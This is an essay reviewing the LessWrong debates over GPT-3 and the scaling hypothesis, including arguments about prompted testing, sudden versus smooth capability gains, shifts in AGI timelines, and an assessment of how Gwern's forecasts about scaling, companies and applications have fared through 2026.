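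nostalgebraist argued that testing a model with prompts confuses its ability to do a task with its ability to guess which task the tester has in mind. A larger model may score higher only because it guesses better. A fairer test would give the model a direct incentive to do the task, usually by training it a little on that task. After researchers trained BERT-Large this way, it did about as well as the prompted GPT-3 on most of the tasks where both had scores, despite being 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its prompted scores showed, or making a model 500 times larger had improved it very little, and nostalgebraist thought no one knew which.

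Translation was the clearest case. A few dozen sentence pairs can't teach anyone French, yet examples in the prompt improved GPT-3's translations. Janus, who writes about language models, looked at the failures without examples and found that GPT-3 often hadn't attempted a translation, but had produced a blank line or repeated the French. The examples seemed to help by making the task clear to a model that could already translate, rather than by teaching it a new skill.

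nostalgebraist's own experience pointed the same way. After reading tens of thousands of samples, nostalgebraist saw no new abilities appear as models grew, only longer stretches before they stopped making sense. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies, turns up alive in the hospital wing, and gives way to a gushing film review. GPT-4 would do this a little less often, but it would still do it.

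This also undermines a measure that Gwern had proposed, the number of samples a person must read to find a good one. For poetry, that number was between 50 and 100 with the largest GPT-2 and about five with GPT-3. The measure doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A student who gets half the questions right in a maths exam probably knows half the material, but a language model may fail unpredictably on questions it can answer, or imitate a student who is bad at maths.

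By the time the draft appeared, nostalgebraist had added notes that weaken its argument. A method published in March 2021 had made GPT models about as good as BERT models of similar size on a standard set of language tests, so it was wrong to say that no one knew what GPT models could do. In early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of difficult tasks, some abilities also appeared suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

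Janus replied with a calculation that is a stronger objection than either note. If a task takes 100 steps and one serious mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. The smooth improvement at each step that nostalgebraist had observed can therefore turn a useless model into a dependable one over a fairly small range of per-step accuracy.

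nostalgebraist hadn't considered this and thought it might explain why arithmetic improved so abruptly. But ordinary writing is a long series of steps too, and its quality rises gradually, since a poor choice of word usually makes a text slightly odd without ruining it. The calculation therefore matters only for tasks that punish single errors, and only while accuracy is passing through the critical range. That is a fair restriction, though it leaves in a great deal of what people would want an AI to do, including programming and mathematical proof.

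They also disagreed about what explained GPT-3's performance. Janus had found that GPT-3 sorted a list of five numbers correctly 28% of the time when asked in plain English, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with no examples but a prompt written like programming documentation. Janus took this to mean that GPT-3 had a real ability to sort, but one that was hard to elicit. nostalgebraist suspected that GPT-3 was blending compressed memories of programming tutorials and had no general method for sorting. On this account, larger models would still have so much to memorise that they could go on imitating reasoning for a long time without learning to reason.

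The draft predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities, and that "little will come of it". This was wrong about the models that followed, but developers also trained those with reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show what pretraining alone would have achieved. The draft's criticism of prompted tests has held up better than its prediction.

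Gwern commented under the draft on how to run a model backwards to recover a prompt, but left the main argument to Janus. LessWrong's editors promoted this post as well, so they had now promoted both sides of the argument. The editor who wrote the notice said the post might be their favourite thing about GPT-3.

### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

The same question came up that November in a debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano expected AI to transform the world through fast but fairly continuous progress, and Yudkowsky expected abrupt jumps. Each thought GPT-3 fitted his own view better.

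A member supporting Christiano posted a chart of language models' loss on Penn Tree Bank over the years, in which GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. The member suggested that people found GPT-3 so impressive because OpenAI had marketed it well, then withdrew the word "marketing" after Gwern replied that OpenAI had put a paper online and hadn't even tweeted about it.

Gwern's main objection was that the chart measured the wrong thing. Nobody can tell from a loss of 0.8 bits per character that a model will be useful when it was mostly useless at 0.9. Gwern wrote an imaginary interview with a forecaster who can extend the line as far as anyone likes, but can't say at what loss a model could hack its way onto the internet, which ability will appear next, or how much money it will make.

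A trend also depends on new methods to keep it going. In Gwern's account, progress consists of many stacked S-shaped curves, each from a method that improves quickly and then levels off. Go programs based on tree search alone had stalled before DeepMind added neural networks to make AlphaGo. On a chart of playing strength, AlphaGo looks like a continuation of the earlier trend, but the trend would have stopped without the new method.

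Christiano wasn't sure he disagreed. He thought Gwern's forecaster was a straw man, because people usually extrapolate performance on the tasks they care about and not just loss. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, another LessWrong post, does this with the benchmark results for OpenAI's eight model sizes. Christiano also thought GPT-3's real lesson was that scaling trends had continued when pessimists had expected them to break, based on weak arguments. Gwern had said nearly the same thing a few comments earlier.

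Most of the remaining argument was between other people. Yudkowsky adopted Gwern's questions as his own and told Christiano he wanted to see the two of them, Christiano and Gwern, fight it out, partly to show people that "it wasn't just me". Christiano offered to make predictions about revenue, jobs or any existing benchmark. The member with the chart found it suspicious that the supposedly sudden changes were always ones nobody could measure, and cited a Google chatbot study in which people's ratings of the replies improved in a straight line as loss fell.

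One participant suggested a way to reconcile the two views. An ability such as arithmetic may improve smoothly along an S-curve as models grow, but laboratories train models at only a few widely spaced sizes. A single jump in size can take a model most of the way up the curve, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. Janus's calculation describes one way the curve could be that steep.

I find the claim that these abilities are unpredictable convincing, but that doesn't mean they appear suddenly. An ability that no one predicted may still turn out to have improved smoothly once someone measures it at enough model sizes.

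Gwern's scorn for extrapolating straight lines is also in some tension with *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which had extrapolated one, though it didn't claim to know what the resulting model could do.

### Did timelines move?

Some members shortened their timelines in 2020. In a thread about early users' results with GPT-3, one wrote that their intuitions had just shifted towards earlier dates. Another had gone from a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10. Both were reacting to what the model had produced. A third member called GPT-3 the "Wright brothers" moment for AGI, citing an outside estimate of its training cost and the improvement between OpenAI's 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. A reader could have reached that view from OpenAI's paper without reading Gwern.

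Jones is the clearest case of someone who acted on a change of mind. Jones dropped everything to work on AI safety, and attributed the change to GPT-3. Nine months after writing the overhang post, Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'" and said that reality had fallen well short of the fears in it. One mistake had been to assume that other people had reacted as strongly. Jones knew of nobody else who had made the same move after GPT-3, even in circles where one might expect it.

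More careful forecasters changed their timelines less. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work. In 2015 Irpan had given it a 10% chance by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2050. In August 2020 Irpan moved those dates to 2035 and 2045 but kept the date for a 90% chance at 2070. The two forecasts are separated by five years of progress, so even this modest shift can't be due entirely to GPT-3, let alone to an essay about it.

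Ajeya Cotra's forecast is better evidence because she posted it on LessWrong in September 2020, after GPT-3 and Gwern's commentary had come out. Her report estimated when training a transformative AI system would become affordable. Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that the report gave about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and that her overall view at the time was close to that.

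Her report also gave members probabilities by year, which Gwern hadn't done. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that the 2020s "should be quite interesting" and praises some old forecasts by the roboticist Hans Moravec, but it gives no odds for AGI by any date. When members compared timelines under Jones's post in early 2022, one had adopted the more aggressive version of Cotra's estimates as a starting point. Another reported that engineers who trained large models often expected AGI in five to ten years, and complained that LessWrong didn't discuss such short timelines enough, which suggests that Gwern hadn't already converted the forum.

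Gwern gives OpenAI much of the credit for the attention GPT-3 received, writing in the summary of *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the model finally drew some public notice after OpenAI opened limited access and people could try it. The essay may have helped readers see an amusing text generator as the start of a trend, and the people who quoted it suggest that it did. But the paper, the public access and the commentary all appeared within a few months, and many members encountered all three.

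The LessWrong surveys can't separate the essay's effect from GPT-3's either. Respondents change from one survey to the next, and any shift to an earlier median date for AGI since 2020 would also reflect the models released after GPT-3. Isolating Gwern's effect would have required asking the same members for their dates before and after they read the essay, and comparing any change with that among members who had used GPT-3 but never read the essay.

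## How have Gwern's forecasts about scaling fared?

Gwern's forecasts are easier to check than his influence, although hardly any include a probability and many have no deadline. He was usually right about what larger models would be able to do, but much less reliable about what companies would do with them.

### Scaling and the race that followed

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern thought models with trillions of parameters were feasible for $10 million to $100 million each, and expected developers to go 100 or even 1,000 times beyond GPT-3. He also guessed from graphs that by 10 trillion parameters, models would master many benchmarks like WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which the model works out which of two things a sentence refers to.

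GPT-3 had scored 78% on WinoGrande. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023, while people score about 94%. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so outsiders can't check the guess about parameters, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said training it cost more than $100 million. The general forecast doesn't depend on these details, and models did keep getting better as developers spent more on them.

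Gwern's forecast about OpenAI's rivals was less accurate. He called an arms race unlikely because Google and DeepMind, despite their money and hardware, lacked "the courage of their convictions" and wouldn't try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late. He proposed watching whether organisations beyond the usual few started building very large models. In late October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, he noted that no other model had yet exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's model.

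In a 2021 LessWrong thread about what it would look like if AGI were very near, Gwern stood by the forecast. He wrote that GPT-3 had used up only one kind of hardware overhang, the amount a company will spend out of an ordinary research budget. Somebody could have gone much further, he argued, for a tenth of the cost of a failed erectile-dysfunction drug. Some had imitated GPT-3, but no one had repeated the jump from GPT-2 by building a model 100 times larger. He wrote that even OpenAI was "resting on its laurels", and that Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had just founded with $124 million, seemed to be making a relaxed start.

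Gwern's standard for a change rose between these two comments. In 2020 the sign was other organisations joining in, but by 2021, when some had, it was a further hundredfold jump. Gwern was also relying on public announcements. DeepMind later disclosed that it had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020, weeks after Gwern's October tally. It didn't announce Gopher until December 2021, so what Gwern read as a lack of conviction was partly a delay in disclosure.

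OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within four months, Microsoft had put a chatbot in its search engine and Google had opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then merged DeepMind with Google Brain. As Gwern recounts in a later note, Pichai had the new laboratory focus on Gemini, a competitor to ChatGPT.

Gwern was right that GPT-3 wouldn't set off this race by itself. That took another two and a half years and a product that ordinary people wanted to use. He expected this because he thought the rivals were too set in their ways, but they changed course within months once they had a commercial reason. Google wasn't too late either, since in late 2026 it is one of the three leading developers, along with OpenAI and Anthropic.

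In October 2025 Gwern added the note "Roughly, yes" to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, beside a passage about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race. In that passage, Gwern imagined models 100 times larger, trained on text, video and robotics data, serving as the core of agents that learn thousands of tasks such as coding. This described the technology remarkably well, but Gwern had called an arms race "unlikely" in the essay. Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, also credits Gwern with anticipating the race. Gwern saw why one would make sense, but expected most companies to miss the point.

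### The forecasts of May 2022

On GPT-3's second anniversary, Gwern listed forecasts, mostly for the following two years. A review of them appeared on r/mlscaling in October 2024, and Gwern has since added his own verdicts in square brackets.

Gwern predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give people direct access to their models. They would use the models behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, and startups would build the striking applications. He calls this "the most important wrong prediction". ChatGPT did come from a startup, but the large companies followed it almost at once. Gwern doesn't feel bad about the mistake, because nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular a slightly improved model with a convenient web page would be.

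That excuses him for missing the date, but it doesn't explain why he expected fear of publicity to outweigh fear of a competitor, particularly when he had asked in his own 2020 essay whether some company would have a "Sputnik moment". The list also included a prediction of at least one complete surprise, in which something would emerge to solve an intractable problem. Gwern's note suggests that this turned out to be ChatGPT, so the same event counts as both a miss and a hit. The hit is weak evidence of foresight, because a surprise was likely in two years of AI research, and ChatGPT became popular without solving anything intractable.

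He did better on video and music. Gwern wrote that video would be the next medium AI mastered, that the remaining work was engineering, which could take a long time, and that whoever did it probably wouldn't release the model. In February 2024, OpenAI showed Sora, which made clips of up to a minute, but didn't release its weights. Tencent and Alibaba released the weights of capable video models, but only after the two years were up.

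He wrote only that someone would get around to music "at some point", and the startups Suno and Udio did. *Grading my 2024 AI predictions* includes a more testable forecast, made in January 2024, that a viral music app, probably Suno, would reach a million users by that July. Its author marked the forecast correct.

After the Chinchilla results showed that developers had been making models too large for their data, Gwern predicted that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM would remain the largest dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters for every token. Gwern expected developers to train models of about that size on much more text instead. Meta's Llama 3.1 fits this closely, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens of training data. The leading companies stopped publishing sizes, so nobody can confirm the prediction for their models. Total parameter counts kept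 growing in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gwern also expected that very few people would get to try the better-trained models and discover what they could do, but anyone can download Llama 3.1.

Gwern predicted "no major progress in self-driving cars", even if robots and general-purpose agents came to work well. He argued that cars couldn't run the largest models, that they had to be extremely reliable to be safe, and that the existing companies had too much invested in old hardware and software. If anyone succeeded, he thought it might be a brash startup starting from scratch. Waymo, one of those existing companies, was giving 50,000 paid driverless rides a week by May 2024 and more than 250,000 by April 2025. A paid driverless service in San Francisco is major progress by any ordinary standard, even though Waymo still served only a handful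 of cities and General Motors' Cruise had to suspend its service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Gwern's reasoning ruled out only one way of building such a service, running a giant general model in the car, but he treated it as ruling out the others too.

His best call was one he hedged. In a list of possible surprises, he wrote "Perhaps math?" and suggested that automated theorem proving might be near a sudden transition. Models were getting good at code and at reasoning in words, they had absorbed a lot of mathematics from text, and developers could combine them with search. The transition came, though mostly after his two years. In October 2026 OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That month Axiom Math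 announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of AI agents had produced a computer-checked version of a 15,000-page classification in 24 days. Some of the new proofs are also elegant. Putera notes that Jared Lichtman, an expert on one problem, judged GPT-5.4 Pro's solution worthy of "The Book", the mathematician Paul Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of perfect proofs.

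Gwern's forecast about China is harder to score, because he called it "overrated probably" without saying who overrated it. Chinese models had produced disappointing samples, and he thought Xi Jinping was damaging the country's technology industry. His view was reasonable in 2022, but by December 2026 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was ahead of every American model of that kind and, by the calculation in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), only about three months behind the best closed models. The gap in hardware is far larger. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Anyone who thought in 2022 that compute would be decisive should be surprised that the models are so close.

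Among his smaller predictions, Gwern had expected very large vision models to stop being fooled by adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. He now writes that researchers abandoned that work before proving it. He marks as "largely true" his prediction that neural networks would take over the analysis of tables of data, but concedes that specialists in the older methods still deny it. He had also hoped for a much larger version of Gato, DeepMind's model for games, chat and robotics, and records the result as unknown because Google moved its effort to Gemini.

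### Gwern's views since 2024

In August 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Gwern, who later put an annotated transcript, *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, on gwern.net. The interview is the closest Gwern has come to giving a date for AGI. Between 2005 and 2010 he expected AGI well after 2050. After AlexNet's success in 2012, his estimated date moved about two years earlier every year. An estimate of 2052, revised at that rate for 12 years, would become 2028, which is the date he gave in the interview, borrowing it from Anthropic.

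He called it "a good personal planning starting point", which is weaker than a forecast. He argued that planning for 2028 would do little harm if the date were wrong, because he probably wouldn't have finished many projects by then anyway. The same argument would justify planning for a fairly unlikely date. For comparison, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives slightly less than a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. That is a different milestone, and the estimate comes from someone whose timelines had just become much shorter.

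Gwern also predicted in the interview that AI would replace workers from the bottom of a company up, with executives last. He expected firms with a person in charge to beat firms run entirely by AI, because AI would be too short-sighted to carry out a new long-term strategy. These predictions are still unresolved. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the gap between tidy and messy tasks among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

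A month after the interview, OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In a LessWrong comment that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog in mid-January, Gwern argued that much of the point of o1 was to produce training data for its successor. If o1 goes down several dead ends on a hard problem before getting the right answer, a developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on what remains, so that it finds the answer more directly. The next model can then solve harder problems and produce better data. DeepMind's game-playing systems had improved in a similar way, by searching for good moves and then training the network to find them with less search.

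Gwern thought companies might therefore keep their best models private and sell smaller, cheaper ones trained on their output. He was surprised that OpenAI had released an expensive version of o1 at all. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts came from an unreleased model, which fits his suggestion, but the companies have kept releasing strong models every few months. In the same comment he dismissed the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek as likely to "chase their tail lights" because it lacked hardware.

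Another member asked where the feedback would come from. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, but nobody can automatically check a summary of a book, or even a proof in ordinary English. Gwern had already allowed for this problem in an edit to the comment. He wrote that he didn't think OpenAI had achieved AGI or was about to, and that until the gains carried over to very different tasks, this kind of training might be a one-time trick for raising benchmark scores.

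In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024, since expanded), his most ambitious recent piece, Gwern still considers the scaling view broadly correct but lists things it doesn't explain. Language models need thousands of times more text than a child hears. They memorise whole pages, which people can't, yet make baffling mistakes that people don't. Even GPT-2 seems to predict text better than people do, while being much worse at almost everything else, so "something is clearly missing" from the simple account of pretraining. This is a substantial concession, because the 2020 essay had described understanding in terms of human-level prediction.

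Gwern's proposed explanation is that memorising too much stops a network from finding general rules. In experiments on "grokking", a small network memorises a set of arithmetic problems but fails on new ones. If training continues for long enough, it sometimes switches to a method that solves those too. Gwern suggests forcing the same change in a language model with perhaps 100 trillion parameters, trained on only about 100 million words of very varied text. Training would alternate between large changes to the parameters, to push the network out of memorised solutions, and smaller changes, to refine whatever it found. He would try this first on small models and difficult arithmetic.

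In the essay's source file, Gwern rates his confidence in the idea as "unlikely". The LessWrong post *Scaling hypothesis 2* objects that, by the Chinchilla formula, making a model infinitely large would reduce the data needed to reach the same loss only about tenfold, while the gap between models and people is a factor of between a thousand and a million. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the reduction is only about fourfold. Gwern answers that formulas fitted to ordinary training don't apply to such a different method. He may be right, but that means size alone can't close the gap, and nobody has tested the training method on a large language model. In 2022 he correctly predicted that dense models would stop growing, but he now thinks Chinchilla gave researchers "the perfect excuse" to stop too soon.

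### Does progress since 2024 support the hypothesis?

GPT-3 was a fairly clean test of the scaling hypothesis, because OpenAI had changed little except the scale. Later models aren't clean tests, because developers now also add a great deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining, let models use more compute while answering, and buy specialised training data. When a new model does better, outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

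Some people see all this as more scaling. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that scaling was continuing and its curve had, if anything, steepened, but that people now had to count the compute a model uses after training as well (quoted in Willison, 2024). Gwern can claim some foresight, since his 2020 essay borrowed the AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison of pretraining to a cake and reinforcement learning to the cherry on top. In the interview he pointed out that big reinforcement learning projects had mostly fizzled outside games before GPT. The best argument for continuity is that reinforcement learning became much more useful once it had a large pretrained model to work on, as one would expect if pretraining supplies most of the ability.

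Others see a change of direction. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, treats the move towards using more compute to answer questions as a new paradigm. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably didn't use a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, which suggests that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning than from further pretraining. If so, reinforcement learning had become a large part of training.

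The more damaging evidence concerns how far the gains spread. On the strong hypothesis, varied training at a large enough scale should produce general ability without anyone teaching each skill. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), the gains from reasoning training didn't carry over from tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics, to those it can't. A senior employee at an AI company took this as a reason to expect AGI later. Models did get better at working on their own, but that was because developers had trained them specifically for it. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* compares paying doctors and other experts to write examples with building the expert systems of earlier decades, when programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software by hand. This looks more like the piecemeal approach Gwern attributed to DeepMind than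 like his own.

Uneven progress could have other causes. Code is plentiful on the internet as well as easy to check, so pretraining would also lead to faster progress on it. The two kinds of training may also become harder to distinguish. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, another version of the technical report, discusses how developers might use the extra compute during training, as Gwern described for o1. The effects could range from a revival of pretraining to a form of self-improvement.

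The scaling hypothesis has done very well as advice about where to put money, since nearly every successful method of the past few years has used more compute, but it has had less support since 2024 as an account of where intelligence comes from. The 2020 essay claimed that general abilities would emerge from one broad kind of training. That is narrower than counting all uses of compute as scaling, which would let almost any result fit the hypothesis. Testing the essay's claim now would mean giving several pretrained models of different sizes exactly the same later training, then measuring them on tasks for which nobody had prepared them.
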